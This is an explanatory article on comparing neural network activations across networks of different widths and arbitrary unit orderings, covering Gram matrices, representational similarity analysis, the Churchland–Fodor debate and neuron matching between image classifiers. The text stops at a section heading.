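# Why neural network activations cannot be compared directly: different widths and arbitrary coordinates

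## What comparing activations means, and what goes wrong

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation vector for that input. People compare activation vectors to find out whether two networks process the same data similarly, or how a single network changes from layer to layer or during training. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) mentions work on learning dynamics, on the effects of width and depth, and on how well one network has acquired another's knowledge. Neuroscientists face a related task when they compare recordings from two brains, or from a brain and a network.

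Subtracting or correlating the activations of two separately trained networks usually gives a meaningless result. This can happen even when the two networks compute exactly the same function. A network with three units is enough to show why.

### Layers, units and the representation matrix

A layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit supplies one coordinate of the activation vector. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The examples below use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The number of units in a layer is its width.

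Comparisons normally use many inputs. If n inputs pass through a layer of p units, their activations form a table with n rows and p columns, called the representation matrix. Row i is the activation vector for input i, and column j contains unit j's activation on each of the n inputs. Some papers put the inputs in the columns instead, as Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) do in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, so it helps to check the convention before reading a formula.

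### Two assumptions behind subtraction and correlation

To measure the distance between two activation vectors, one subtracts them coordinate by coordinate, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. For this to work, the vectors must have the same number of coordinates, since otherwise some would have no counterpart. Position 5 in one network must also mean the same thing as position 5 in the other, since the calculation pairs coordinates by position alone.

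The activations of two neural networks generally can't be compared neuron by neuron, because the networks may have different widths and their coordinates are arbitrary. Williams, Kunz and colleagues write in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that even when two networks receive the same inputs, "there is no direct correspondence between the neurons". Both problems also occur in current language models. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, note that models of different architectures often have activation vectors of different lengths, and that one network's activations might match another's except for trivial differences such as reordered axes or flipped signs.

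Training labels fix what each position in a classifier's output layer means, but not what each unit in a hidden layer means. If output coordinate 5 is the score for "dog" in one network, it is the score for "dog" in every network trained with the same list of labels, so it makes sense to subtract one network's output vector from another's.

Correlation ignores differences in scale and offset, so it seems to avoid the problem. But the word can refer to two different calculations, which are easy to confuse.

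One calculation correlates two activation vectors for the same input, which are matching rows of the two representation matrices. It treats the units as the data points, so the vectors must have equal length, and each unit in one must correspond to the unit with the same index in the other.

The other correlates one unit's values across all the inputs with another unit's values across the same inputs, so it compares a column of one matrix with a column of the other. Here the inputs are the data points, and they correspond because both networks received the same ones. The networks don't need equal widths for any single correlation. But someone still has to choose which column of the second matrix to compare with column 1 of the first, and choosing column 1 again pairs the units by index, as before.

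### Two networks with the same function

An example network, A, has two inputs, one hidden layer of three ReLU units, a single output and no biases. The hidden units have incoming weights (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so the first receives the first input, the second receives the second input, and the third receives their sum. Each unit passes on what it receives, or zero if that is negative. The output weights are (1, 2, −1), so the output is the first unit's activation, plus twice the second's, minus the third's.

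For the input (1,0), the activation vector is (1,0,1) and the output is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. For (0,1), the activation vector is (0,1,1) and the output is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. For (1,1), the activation vector is (1,1,2) and the output is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1.

Network B has the same three units in a different order: A's second unit comes first, then A's third, then A's first. The output weights move with them and become (2, −1, 1). Since the output is a sum, and B adds up the same three terms in another order, B gives the same output as A on the three inputs here and on any other input. Subtracting the activations gives this:

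| Input | A's activations | B's activations | A minus B | Length of difference | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | 0 |
| (0,1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1,1) | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |

Every difference vector has length √2, about 1.41. Within network A, the activation vectors for any two of the three inputs are also √2 apart. Judged by subtraction, switching from A to B therefore matters as much as switching from one input to another, even though both networks compute the same function.

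Subtracting activation vectors can also make different inputs look the same. B's activation vector for the input (1,0) is (0,1,1), which is also A's activation vector for the input (0,1). The distance between the two vectors is zero, even though the networks give different outputs for these inputs.

Correlation works no better. Across the three inputs, A's first unit takes the values 1, 0, 1 and B's first unit takes the values 0, 1, 1, which gives a correlation of −0.5. The second units (0, 1, 1 in A and 1, 1, 2 in B) correlate at 0.5, and so do the third units. Correlating the two networks' activation vectors for a single input gives −0.5 for each of the three inputs. From these numbers alone, a reader would conclude that the networks were weakly related at best.

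Correlating every unit of A with every unit of B reveals the correct pairing. Three of the nine correlations are perfect: A's first unit with B's third, A's second with B's first, and A's third with B's second. They can be found by eye in a network this small, but matching the neurons of real image classifiers requires a search algorithm.

### A third network, one unit wider

Network C is network A with the third unit split in two. Each copy has incoming weights (1,1) divided by √2, so its activation is A's third activation divided by √2. Each copy's output weight is −1/√2, so it contributes −1/√2 × 1/√2 = −1/2 times A's third activation to the output. Together, the two copies contribute −1 times that activation, the same as the original unit.

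C's activation vectors for the three inputs are (1, 0, 0.71, 0.71), (0, 1, 0.71, 0.71) and (1, 1, 1.41, 1.41). Its outputs are still 0, 1 and 1, and again they agree with A's on every possible input. But C has width 4 and A has width 3, so subtracting C's activation vectors from A's is undefined.

Klabunde and colleagues describe two ways to make the lengths agree: appending columns of zeros to the narrower representation matrix, or shrinking the wider one with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. With a zero appended, A's first activation vector becomes (1,0,1,0), and its distance from C's is about 0.77. For the third input the distance is 1.53. The vectors can now be subtracted, but the distances are not zero even though the two networks have identical outputs, because padding makes the lengths equal without changing what each position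 means.

### What stays the same in all three

One can examine how A's responses to different inputs relate to each other, do the same for B, and then compare the results, instead of comparing A's response to an input directly with B's. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) call this their key insight in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, though neuroscientists had used the same approach before them.

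The standard tool is the inner product: multiply two activation vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. For A's first two inputs that is 1×0 + 0×1 + 1×1 = 1. Doing this for every pair of inputs produces an n-by-n table, the Gram matrix, which many papers call the representational similarity matrix. For network A it is:

| | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(1,0)** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
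| **(0,1)** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **(1,1)** | 3 | 3 | 6 |

B has the same Gram matrix, and so does C. For example, the inner product for the first two inputs is 0×1 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 1 in B and 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in C.

Theiss and colleagues write the Gram matrix as a sum of tables, one per unit, which shows why reordering the units doesn't change it. In each table, the entry for two inputs is the unit's activation on one times its activation on the other. A's first unit, with the values 1, 0, 1, adds 1 to the entry for the first and third inputs. The second unit adds 0, and the third, with the values 1, 1, 2, adds 2, for a total of 3. Reordering the units only changes the order in which the tables are added.

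The same form accounts for C. Scaling a unit's activation by a factor multiplies its table by the square of that factor. The example scales each copy in C by 1/√2 so that each contributes half of the original table and the two halves add up to the whole. If both copies had kept the full activation and split the output weight between them, the network would still have computed the same function, but the third unit would have counted twice in the Gram matrix, so duplicating a unit this way does change the geometry.

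The size of the Gram matrix depends on the number of inputs, not on the layer's width, so the matrices of any two layers can be compared if the layers received the same inputs. The matrix also determines the distance between every pair of activation vectors. For example, the squared distance between A's first two activation vectors is 2 + 2 − 2×1 = 2, so the distance is √2 ≈ 1.41, as before.

The Gram matrix does not show what each unit does, how many units there are, or what the output weights are. Replacing A's output weights (1, 2, −1) with any other three numbers changes the outputs but not the Gram matrix. More generally, Klabunde and colleagues note that models with similar representations can have different outputs, and that models with similar outputs can have different representations.

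### Permutations, rotations and invariance

The step from A to B is a permutation, which reorders the units without changing any values. B's representation matrix is A's multiplied on the right by a permutation matrix P, a square matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Williams and colleagues use this case to show that subtraction fails, because the difference between a matrix and its reordered copy is not zero "except in very special cases". Network C contains one of these exceptions, since its last two units are identical and swapping them leaves the matrix unchanged.

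A permutation is a special case of an orthogonal transformation, which is any rotation or reflection of activation space and preserves all lengths and angles. For example, the reordering from A to B is a rotation by 120 degrees around the diagonal on which all three coordinates are equal. The Gram matrix of a representation matrix R is R times its transpose, RRᵀ. Applying an orthogonal transformation Q to the activations turns the Gram matrix into RQQᵀRᵀ, which equals RRᵀ because QQᵀ is the identity. The Gram matrix therefore stays the same under every orthogonal transformation, including many that do more than reorder units.

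A function-preserving change to a network's weights alters the activations but leaves the output the same for every possible input. The step from A to B is one such change, and it works for any nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives a short proof. Write the network as W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ holds the incoming weights, W₂ holds the output weights and σ is the nonlinearity. Reordering the hidden units with a permutation matrix P replaces W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. Because σ treats every coordinate alike, σ(PW₁x) equals Pσ(W₁x). The new output is therefore W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x), which equals the original output because PᵀP is the identity.

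A general rotation does not pass through. Rotate the first two coordinates of A's activations by 45 degrees and the vector (0,1,1) becomes (−0.71, 0.71, 1). The Gram matrix is unchanged, and suitably rotated output weights would still give the right output, but no ReLU unit can produce −0.71. As Klabunde and colleagues report, the only invertible linear maps that pass through a ReLU layer are permutations combined with positive rescaling of individual units. (The main data path of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has no such nonlinearity acting on it directly, and there rotations can be function-preserving.)

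Rescaling is also a symmetry. Since ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for every positive α, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its output weight by α leaves the network's output unchanged. If we double the incoming weights of A's third unit and halve its output weight, the activations for the first input change from (1,0,1) to (1,0,2), while the output stays at 0. Unlike reordering, this changes the Gram matrix, whose first entry goes from 2 to 5. Comparing Gram matrices therefore removes the effect of reordering units, but only partly removes the effects of other changes to the activations that leave the output the same.

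The activation function affects which weight changes leave a network's output unchanged. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, while ReLU networks also have one free scaling factor per hidden unit, a symmetry that fails for common alternatives such as the sigmoid and tanh. A tanh unit does allow a sign flip, because reversing the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) cites earlier work that found redundancies beyond permutation and scaling in two-layer ReLU networks.

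A measure is invariant to a class of transformations if its value stays the same when any transformation from that class is applied to either network's activations, independently of the other's. The Euclidean distance between two networks' activations stays the same if the neurons of both are reordered in the same way, but it changes if the reorderings differ, and nothing makes two separately trained networks share an ordering. A comparison of Gram matrices is invariant to permutations and all other orthogonal transformations, even when a different one is applied to each network.

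Another method is alignment, which means fitting a map from one activation space to the other before subtracting. For A and B, the map reorders the coordinates. For A and C, we pad A with a zero and then rotate its last two coordinates by 45 degrees, which turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). The difference is zero after either alignment.

More invariance is not always better, because a measure cannot distinguish between things it treats as equivalent. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of applying a permutation-invariant measure to the outputs of two classifiers. If one classifier always put all its confidence in "cat" and the other always in "dog", the measure would score them as identical.

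### Why training gives no unit a fixed position

Even if two networks have the same architecture and training data, we have no reason to expect their units to end up in the same order, because each network starts training from different random weights.

A training run starts from random weights, and researchers call this random starting point the seed. In a standard layer, every unit's starting weights are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Suppose a run ends with a certain unit in position 5. Now reorder the starting weights, both incoming and outgoing, so that this unit begins in position 2, and train on the same data in the same way. The rule for adjusting weights does not depend on a unit's position, so the second run goes through the same steps and ends with the same unit in position 2. Both starting points were equally likely, so both results are equally likely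 too, as is every other ordering of the units.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure of similarity should be invariant to rotations of the activations as well as reorderings of the neurons. One of their reasons applies to networks whose starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. Training such a network with a fixed rotation of its activations in place does not change the probabilities of the possible training runs.

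A layer of p units has p! orderings (p factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to p). Network A has 6 orderings, a layer of ten units has 3,628,800, and for a layer of 512 units the count has 1,167 digits. In a network with several hidden layers, the counts multiply because each layer can be reordered independently.

The best case for subtraction is two networks, trained from different seeds, that learn exactly the same 512 distinct units and differ only in their order. A random reordering leaves one unit in its original place on average, whatever the width, so about 511 of the 512 coordinates in the difference vector would compare unrelated units. Real pairs of networks differ more than this, since they need not learn the same units. A large difference vector could come from a change of order or a change in what the networks have learned, and the vector doesn't show which.

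## Networks with different numbers of hidden units

If two networks have the same number of hidden units, one's activation vector can be subtracted from the other's, even if the result means little. If one has three hidden units and the other has ten, this is impossible because the vectors have different lengths. Philosophers of mind encountered this problem around 1990 while debating whether two people can share a concept. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) responded in *How Can I Know What You Think?* with an experiment on small networks that classified colours, and a journal article on the same method followed in 2000.

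### The dispute over Churchland's state spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that the activation space of a neural network is a space of meanings. Each activation vector is a point in the space, and nearby points stand for similar things. The proposal fits findings that people's judgements of similarity agree well with one another, that people identify a word faster just after a related word, and that they treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

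On Churchland's account, your concept of a dog is similar to mine if the two occupy similar positions in the same space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in a 1992 book that he must then explain when your space and mine are the same. They argued that the spaces must at least have the same dimensions. But these are supposed to be dimensions of meaning, so to match them up we would already have to know whether a dimension of your space means the same as a dimension of mine. They wrote that this is "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".

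Laakso and Cottrell restated the objection for neural networks. Two networks may have different numbers of units, and their weights differ, so their spaces may differ both in the number of dimensions and in the dimensions themselves. It is then unclear how anyone could tell that the networks represent their inputs in the same way. Laakso and Cottrell accepted the objection's claim that, in Churchland's theory, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the other representations in the same space. They rejected its further claim that nobody could ever determine whether two spaces contain the same relations, or even similar ones.

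One proposal is that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same pattern of distances to the other points in their own space. Checking this requires knowing which input produced each point, but not what any dimension means or how many dimensions there are.

Researchers already used cluster analysis to look at such relations. It joins the nearest activation vectors step by step into a tree. In 1987, Sejnowski and Rosenberg applied it to NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Their tree put the hard "c" next to "k" and separated vowels from consonants. Researchers could compare two such trees by eye, but Laakso and Cottrell knew of no accepted way to quantify their similarity.

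### The colour experiment

Their own measure computes the Euclidean distance between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates one network's list of distances with the other's. With m inputs, each list has m(m−1)/2 entries, whatever the width of the layer. Rotating or reflecting one network's activation space does not change its distances, and neither does adding the same vector to all its activations. The correlation also removes any difference in overall scale.

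We can apply the measure to networks A and C from the previous section, which have three and four hidden units. In both networks, the activations for the three inputs used there are all 1.41 apart, so the correlation is undefined because the distances don't vary. Adding the input (0,0), which gives zero activation in every hidden unit, adds distances of 1.41, 1.41 and 2.45. Both networks have the same six distances, so the correlation is 1.

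However, two systems can have a correlation of 1 without having equal distances. Distances of 1, 2, 3 in one system correlate perfectly with distances of 11, 12, 13 in another, although the inputs are almost equally far apart in the second system and not in the first. The measure is therefore looser than the criterion Laakso and Cottrell set out to test.

They trained their networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data came from a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures how much light a sample reflects at each wavelength, and each sample had 61 readings between 400 and 700 nanometres. For the first experiment Laakso and Cottrell kept 12 of the readings and wrote them in different ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species:

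| Encoding | How it presents a sample | Input units |
|---|---|---|
| Real | each reading as a number between 0 and 1 | 12 |
| Binary | each reading as eight binary digits | 96 |
| Gaussian | each reading as a bump of activity spread over five units | 60 |
| Sequential | the sample's number in the data file, one unit per decimal digit | 3 |

The sequential encoding contains no measurement of light. It can still support the task because the file was sorted by colour, with 115 reds first and then 120 yellows, so a sample's number carries information about its label. In the resulting input space, sample 345 is as close to sample 245 as sample 244 is, because each differs from 245 by one in a single digit.

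Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units for each encoding, starting each network from different random weights. They used backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each weight to reduce the error, and kept the weights that did best on 104 samples held out from training. The correlations between hidden layers all exceeded 0.87 among networks with the same encoding, and 0.8 between networks with real, binary and Gaussian inputs. Correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

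Some of the agreement across encodings is less surprising because the inputs were already similar. Laakso and Cottrell applied the same measure to the inputs and found, against their expectation, that the real and Gaussian encodings correlated at nearly 1. Networks that start from almost the same geometry could end with similar geometries even if training contributed little. The binary encoding correlated with those two at only about 0.6, so the agreement between its hidden layers and theirs is more informative. The sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the rest.

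The second experiment varied the width. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with one to ten hidden units on the real encoding, now with all 61 readings, and on a variant of the sequential encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. For the others, they reported these average correlations:

| Comparison | Real encoding | Sequential encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of different widths, 3 to 10 units | 0.934 | 0.934 |
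| Hidden layers of ten 5-unit networks with different starting weights | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| Hidden layer and input patterns, 3 to 10 units | 0.232 | 0.333 |

Changing the number of hidden units made no more difference than changing the starting weights. The low correlations with the input patterns rule out the explanation that every hidden layer copied its input.

The shared labels probably account for part of the agreement. A network that has learned the task tends to put samples of one colour close together and samples of different colours far apart, and this alone makes two tables of distances resemble each other. But shared labels don't guarantee a high score. In the second experiment, the hidden layers of networks with real inputs correlated at only about 0.3 with those of networks with sequential inputs, even though both had learned the same five labels. Laakso and Cottrell thought the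 shorter training was the most likely cause, but did not report testing this. Their evidence that width makes little difference is therefore stronger than their evidence that the encoding makes little difference.

### Matching distances and matching content

Churchland called this work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. It does answer the claim about measurement, because two activation spaces with different numbers of dimensions can have similar relations among their points, and anyone with the activations can check whether they do. Laakso and Cottrell took from Churchland the premise that such relations amount to meaning, and their experiment does not test it.

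Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. In a neural space, each dimension is a neuron, and a position along it is that neuron's level of activity. In a semantic space, each dimension is a property, such as hardness or weight, and a position along it is the degree to which the thing represented has that property. They had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts. They argued that the colour experiment concerns how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, and that an answer to that question need not apply to meaning.

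One of Fodor and Lepore's examples is the concept of Nebraska. You believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your semantic space then has a dimension, nearness to Guadalajara, that mine lacks. Fodor and Lepore held that the geometry does not determine how much this difference counts against the similarity of our concepts, and that similarity across semantic spaces with different dimensions is undefined. They also doubted that similarity could replace sameness in a theory of meaning, since lying in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead but does not make the sentence "he is dead" true.

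They also denied that Churchland's proposal works even for brain states. Suppose that a pattern of activity in a group of neurons causes an animal to flee. If the same neurons were in a larger brain, with their connections to one another intact, the same pattern might cause something else or nothing at all, because its effect depends on what the neurons connect to outside the group. Similarly, the effect of a hidden layer's activations in an artificial network depends on the output weights, and a table of distances contains no information about those weights.

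The passage Fodor and Lepore quote from Churchland allows the smaller space to lie inside the larger one at any orientation, and so does a comparison of distances. Fodor and Lepore therefore read the proposal too narrowly when they took it to require that the smaller space's dimensions be a subset of the larger one's. For example, network A's third unit is not among network C's four units, since C has only two scaled-down copies of it, but A's activation space still fits inside C's as a tilted three-dimensional slice with every distance preserved.

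Researchers can therefore use Laakso and Cottrell's measure to test whether two layers arrange the same inputs in the same way without taking a position on meaning. They need a further argument to conclude that the layers represent the same thing.

### Padding, truncation and separate reduction

Padding the shorter activation vector with a zero makes subtraction possible, but the zero has no natural place, and the distance depends on where it goes. As the previous section showed, A's vector for the input (1,0), padded at the end, is still 0.77 away from C's vector (1, 0, 0.71, 0.71). With the zero at the front, A's vector becomes (0,1,0,1) and the distance rises to 1.61, although neither network has changed.

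Truncation removes coordinates from the wider vector until both vectors have the same number of coordinates. If we drop C's last unit, its vector for the same input becomes (1, 0, 0.71), which is 0.29 from A's vector (1, 0, 1). If we drop C's first unit instead, its vector becomes (0, 0.71, 0.71), and the distance is 1.26. The order of the units is arbitrary, so we have no reason to prefer one cut over the other. A cut can also remove information that the network uses. Without its first unit, C has the activation vector (0, 0, 0) for both (1, −1) and (0, 0), but the full network outputs 1 for the first input and 0 for the second.

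Principal component analysis, run separately on each network, can reduce both to the same number of components, and the directions it keeps do not depend on the order of the units. But a direction and its opposite account for exactly the same variation, so the sign of every component is arbitrary, and subtracting one network's components from the other's gives a result that depends on the signs chosen. With ten components, there are 1,024 ways to choose them.

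The order of the components also causes trouble. If two components have nearly the same variance, a small difference between the networks can reverse their order. Subtraction will then pair one network's fourth component with the other network's counterpart of its fifth.

Exact ties are worse, and A and C both have one. The activation vectors for (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are all 1.41 apart, so they form an equilateral triangle. Its variance is the same in every direction within its plane, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane are equally good principal components. Each corner is 0.82 from the centre, so the reduced vectors for a single input can differ between A and C by anything from 0 to 1.63, depending on which directions the software returns for each. The distances between the vectors within each network remain 1.41.

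We could instead choose the signs and directions that make the two networks match as closely as possible, but that would be a form of alignment, like the rotation after the padding in the previous section.

### The correspondency problem and RSA

Neuroscientists face a harder version of this problem when they compare a computational model of vision with a brain scan. The model has units, while the scan has voxels, small blocks of tissue in which functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a signal related to blood flow. The numbers of units and voxels differ, and each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so it has no obvious partner among the model's units. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) called such difficulties "correspondency problems" in *Representational similarity analysis*. They also arise when researchers compare two people's brains, the brains of different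 species, or fMRI and electrical recordings from the same brain.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also compares relations between inputs. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* describes RSA as an evolution of Laakso and Cottrell's method. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini demonstrated RSA on fMRI responses to pictures of objects. They related activity in early visual cortex and in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, to computational models of widely varying complexity.

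Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe how to compare a brain region with a layer of a model. A researcher first records the region's activity pattern and the layer's activation vector for each stimulus. Within each system, the researcher then measures how much the patterns for each pair of stimuli differ. The results go into a representational dissimilarity matrix, a symmetric table with one row and one column per stimulus and zeros on the diagonal. With six stimuli, each table contains 15 pairwise differences, whether the patterns came from 300 voxels or 4,000 model units. Finally, the researcher correlates the matching entries of the two tables.

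A popular measure of dissimilarity is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across units or voxels. As MRC CBU's *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience* explains, it is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. The correlation is valid here because both patterns come from the same system, so position 5 is the same unit or voxel in each.

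The choice of distance still affects which differences between networks the comparison ignores. For network A, for network C, and for A with a fourth unit that is silent (zero on every input), the dissimilarities are:

| Pair of inputs | Euclidean distance, all three networks | Correlation distance, A | Correlation distance, C | Correlation distance, A plus silent unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
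| (1,0) and (1,1) | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.29 |

The correlation distance first subtracts each pattern's average across the units. Splitting a unit or adding a silent one changes that average, though reordering the units does not. Euclidean distance is therefore safer for comparing two artificial networks of different widths, unless there is a reason to disregard a layer's average activation. Neuroscientists sometimes have such a reason, because other analyses already cover a region's average response.

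Researchers often compare the tables with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the dissimilarities in each table from smallest to largest and correlates the ranks. Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend a rank correlation when one cannot assume that the dissimilarities in the two systems are linearly related, as between fMRI data and a model. In the table above, the pair (1,0) and (0,1) has the largest correlation distance in every network and the other two pairs tie, so each rank correlation is 1 although the values differ. Other networks and inputs may not agree this well. Ranks discard the sizes of the gaps between dissimilarities, so a system in which two categories lie far apart can get the same score as one in which they barely separate.

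Each stimulus contributes to many entries of a dissimilarity table, so the entries are not independent and the usual significance test for a correlation does not apply. Researchers instead shuffle the stimulus labels of one table, moving its rows and columns together, and recompute the correlation. Repeating this many times shows how high the correlation tends to be when the tables are unrelated.

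Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that a direct comparison would need a map from model units to voxels, which is difficult to fit and generally takes a separate set of data. RSA needs neither the map nor the extra data, and it became popular. *The topology of representational geometry* reports that *Representational similarity analysis* has more than 3,300 citations and that Spearman correlation is common in neuroimaging studies.

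The philosophical objection to the measure also applies to the method. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* gives the example of two people who each represent a dog by two numbers, one small and one medium. The numbers stand for size and speed for one person, and for usefulness and furriness for the other. The positions match, but the people represent different things about the dog. Networks can likewise rely on quite different features of their inputs and still produce similar tables.

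### Changes to RSA since 2008

Much of the later work on RSA deals with noise. Two stimuli that evoke no response in a brain region produce patterns of pure noise, whose correlation is near 0. Their correlation distance is therefore near 1, although nobody could use the recordings to tell the stimuli apart. Many researchers now prefer Euclidean distance, or Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the measurements are noisy.

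Noise also inflates distances. Suppose two stimuli evoke identical responses in 100 voxels, and each measurement adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to every voxel. The true distance is zero, but the expected squared distance between the measured patterns is 200, because each voxel contributes a variance of 1 from each pattern. If every pair of stimuli has the same noise, all the squared distances rise by the same amount on average and stay in the same order, but uneven noise can also change the order.

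A cross-validated distance removes this bias. The researcher measures each pattern at least twice, takes the difference between the two stimuli in each repetition, multiplies the differences from two repetitions voxel by voxel and adds up the products. Independent noise cancels on average, so the expected distance between two identical responses is zero. Individual estimates can be negative, and replacing the negative ones with zeros would bring the bias back.

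The tables can be compared with Spearman's correlation, but the standard version is biased towards models that predict many equal dissimilarities. A newer variant avoids this by averaging the score over all possible ways of breaking the ties. Other measures correct for the dependence between entries that share a stimulus. One of these is equivalent to CKA, a score that machine-learning researchers use to compare layers, when the distances are squared Euclidean and the noise is equal and independent.

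An artificial network normally gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, so two networks can be compared without repeated measurements or corrections for noise. The comparison still depends on the choice of inputs, and adding a single one can change the result. In network A, the three original inputs are all equally far apart, so its distances cannot be correlated with another network's until the fourth input makes them vary.

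## Matching neurons between image classifiers trained from different seeds

A table of distances describes a whole layer at once, so it cannot show whether a particular unit in one network has a counterpart in another. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues looked for such counterparts in image classifiers. They trained four networks from different seeds, all on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks had the same architecture, a slightly modified version of the 2012 classifier AlexNet. Each network's first guess was right for between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images. Accuracies this close could mean that the networks had learned the same features, or different features that work equally well.

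The networks have five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers. A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position of the image, so one filter produces a grid of activations (55 by 55 in conv1). Li and colleagues treated each filter as one unit, so conv1 has 96 units. They treated each position in each image as a separate data point. The original AlexNet divided some layers between two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed this division because they wanted any grouping among the units to come from training.

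### The matrix of correlations

For a pair of networks, Net1 and Net2, Li and colleagues correlated every unit in a layer of Net1 with every unit in the same layer of Net2. In conv1 this gives a 96-by-96 matrix, with a row for each unit of Net1 and a column for each unit of Net2. For the example networks A and B from the first section, and the three inputs used there, the matrix is:

| | B's unit 1 | B's unit 2 | B's unit 3 |
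|---|---|---|---|
| **A's unit 1** | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **A's unit 2** | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **A's unit 3** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If we correlated A's units with each other, the diagonal would contain only 1s, since every unit correlates perfectly with itself. Between two networks, the diagonal pairs units by their arbitrary indices, so its entries are no more informative than any others. The diagonal shows how well the networks agree only after we list B's units in the order 3, 1, 2, which moves the three perfect correlations onto it.

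The free rescaling of ReLU units changes the Gram matrix but not these correlations. Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

### Two ways to choose partners

The simpler rule pairs each unit of Net1 with the unit of Net2 it correlates with most, as given by the largest entry in its row. Several units of Net1 may share a partner, and some units of Net2 may have none. Graph theorists call this a semi-matching.

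The stricter rule, bipartite matching, uses every unit in each network exactly once and maximizes the total correlation of the pairs. A and B have only six possible assignments:

| Partner of A's unit 1 | Partner of A's unit 2 | Partner of A's unit 3 | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's unit 1 | B's unit 2 | B's unit 3 | 0.5 |
| B's unit 1 | B's unit 3 | B's unit 2 | 0 |
| B's unit 2 | B's unit 1 | B's unit 3 | 2 |
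| B's unit 2 | B's unit 3 | B's unit 1 | 0.5 |
| B's unit 3 | B's unit 1 | B's unit 2 | 3 |
| B's unit 3 | B's unit 2 | B's unit 1 | 2 |

The fifth assignment has the highest total, 3, and recovers the reordering that produced B from A. Semi-matching finds the same pairs here because the three row maxima are in different columns.

When two units correlate best with the same candidate, matching the most correlated pair first can give a lower total correlation than another assignment would. Suppose one unit correlates at 0.9 and 0.8 with two candidates, and another unit correlates with them at 0.85 and 0.1. Matching the 0.9 pair first leaves the second unit with a correlation of 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The other assignment gives 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65.

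The 96 units in conv1 have too many possible one-to-one assignments to check them all, since the number of assignments is 150 digits long. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) explains why this is unnecessary. We first let each unit be split among several partners and record the shares in a table. No share can be negative, and every row and column must add up to 1. A one-to-one assignment is the special case in which every share is 0 or 1. To score a table, we multiply each share by the corresponding correlation and add up the results.

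Every such table of shares is a weighted average of one-to-one assignments (the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem). Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. For example, an equal mixture of the last two assignments in the table above scores 2.5, halfway between 3 and 2. Allowing shares therefore doesn't change the maximum score, but it turns the problem into a linear program, which means maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. Standard solvers repeatedly improve a solution until it is provably optimal. For n units, the computing time grows roughly as n³ log n.

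### Which units have a partner

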